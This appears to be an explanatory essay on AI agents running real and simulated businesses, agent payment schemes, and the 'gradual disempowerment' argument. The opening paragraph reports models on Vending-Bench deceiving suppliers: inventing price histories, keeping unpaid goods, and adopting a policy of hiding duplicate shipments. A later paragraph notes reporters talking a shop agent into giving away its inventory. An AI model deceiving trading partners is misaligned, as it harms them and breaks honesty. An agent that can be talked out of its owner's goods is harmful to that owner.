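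Cheating is another reason to be careful with simulated income. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Real suppliers could respond by stopping deliveries or suing, so an agent might not keep all of that income outside a simulation.

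### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, made up of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it lost money over about a month. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

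The next phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools. By December, loss-making weeks had become rare, and the business had expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

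Claudius still needed people to stop it from making bad deals. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told it that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tested the agent outside its own offices, and that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away its entire inventory.

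So Claudius did improve, but its business was unusually easy to run. Claudius paid no rent for its fridge's space in the lunchroom, and most of its customers worked for the company that made Claudius.

### A shop, a café and three websites

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that pay rent and wages. It gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna chose the name, the design and the stock, and hired two clerks, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. In August it dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

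By September, the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the remaining $2,500 could not have covered much of the stock, the computing and the wages of two clerks, who work full time according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs presumably pays some of these costs separately.

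An agent called Mona runs the company's café in Stockholm. Mona has made some odd deals, including one in which a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts revenue in the first fourteen days at more than $4,000. But Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded (quoted in Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). By June, the café had about $1,700 left of its original $28,000 (18,486 of 300,000 kronor), according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the fall may not be a loss, because the lease required a $13,000 deposit, which would explain almost half of it if the deposit came out of the same money.

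The losses are weaker evidence against the agents than the eggs are, because new cafés and boutiques run by people also often lose money for months, and Andon Labs had no human-run branch for comparison.

A purely digital business should suit an agent better. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small ones and put a network of agents called Steve in charge. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's own figures from November. One business's monthly revenue had grown by 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. An owner can raise revenue, however, by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. The businesses also already had customers when Skyfall bought them, so Steve did not have to find the first ones.

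Ethan Mollick tested that harder step, starting from nothing, with Fable 5.2. He asked it for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He wrote in One Useful Thing that the model considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment salespeople which water and park projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. It estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, said he would have been impressed by the same work from a team of MBA students. He stopped at a demonstration because he feared customers would pay for a poor service, so the business earned nothing. He suspected it could be a serious attempt with a few hours of human work a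 week.

The table sets the financial results beside the human help.

| Business | Result in real money | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend in early 2025 | A loss | Restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler |
| Project Vend in late 2025 | Few loss-making weeks | Checked purchases, delivered goods and stopped bad deals |
| Andon Market | $40,000 less in the account after five months | Signed the lease, helped with permits and served in the shop |
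| Andon Café | 281,514 kronor less in under three months | Made the food and coffee, and looked after the register |
| Skyfall AI's businesses | Mixed revenue, profit unknown | Bought the businesses and approved the main decisions |
| Prebid Brief | Nothing earned | Stopped it before launch |

Some of this help is physical work, which is little evidence about an agent's business sense, but the rest is harder to dismiss. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) quotes one of Andon Labs' founders as saying that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. One of the shop's clerks said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

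Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The vending machine at Anthropic became profitable later that year. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform its agents use, to other companies. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and access to bank accounts, but the businesses running on it were still losing money, according to the Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

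### Paying and proving who is behind an agent

Payment companies are building ways for agents to buy things without posing as people. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, a customer signs a digital mandate, for example to spend up to $200 on concert tickets. The shop and the bank can then check that the agent stayed within it. Visa and Mastercard have developed credentials for agents that shops can recognize. Because these schemes connect each purchase to a person or a company, they make it easier for an agent to spend its owner's money without making it easier for the agent to have money of its own.

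Also in 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a payment protocol with fewer requirements. A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays at once in a digital currency, usually one tied to the dollar. The agent needs only a wallet with money in it, so x402 would suit an agent with no known owner much better than a bank card would.

An agent that can fill in an ordinary checkout page doesn't need any of these schemes. Shops that want to know when a customer is an agent can't rely on a separate channel for agents, because an agent can still use the ordinary checkout. Shops would have to check every customer, which would inconvenience the human ones.

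In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked whether people design a market of AI agents deliberately or let it emerge by accident, and how easily money and shocks pass between it and the human economy. They thought the world was heading for an accidental market closely connected to the human economy, in which agents could trade faster than people can supervise and a crash could spread beyond the market. They proposed designing "sandbox" economies instead, with credentials that establish an agent's identity and record. One of their ideas was to give each person's agent the same budget of virtual money to bid for scarce resources in an auction, so that rich users cannot simply outbid poor ones.

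Equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bargaining. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000. Some employees' agents got better prices than others', but the employees could not tell. Computer use also makes a sandbox harder to maintain, since an agent that can use any website can trade outside it.

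### Gradual disempowerment

If agents did become good at business, people might lose influence over companies and governments as well as their jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can go elsewhere. Governments need soldiers and taxpayers, and they lose revenue if they ruin their taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose less by ignoring people, and competition favors those that hand the most roles to AI. Companies that need few workers could then lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that rely on taxes from those companies would have less reason to refuse.

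This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each firm or ministry sensibly chooses the cheaper and better worker, and eventually people can no longer change course.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because many of their governments rely little on taxes from ordinary people and listen to them less. But Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, put the money into a public fund. This suggests that people can keep their influence after their labor stops mattering if they already have strong institutions, though Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work.

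One reply is that people would still own the companies and the machines, and could live on the profits or tax them. This works better for shareholders than for the majority, who own little. Property and votes also depend on a state to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what that state would do once it no longer needed most of its citizens.

Another reply is that trustworthy AI would solve the problem. If everyone had an honest and capable agent, it could warn them about a harmful law and help them organize against it. That would be an advantage over today, when few people have time to read legislation. But a company's agent would be just as loyal to the company, and probably better funded. An agent that does what its user wants also doesn't help much if the user is losing to a less scrupulous competitor.

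The argument is also weaker for the next few years than for the more distant future. Firms with drop-in remote workers would still need people for physical work, so nurses and electricians would keep their power to strike. Accountants might lose theirs much earlier, so the first political effect could be a shift of influence between groups of workers. People as a whole might lose influence only once machines can do the physical work too.
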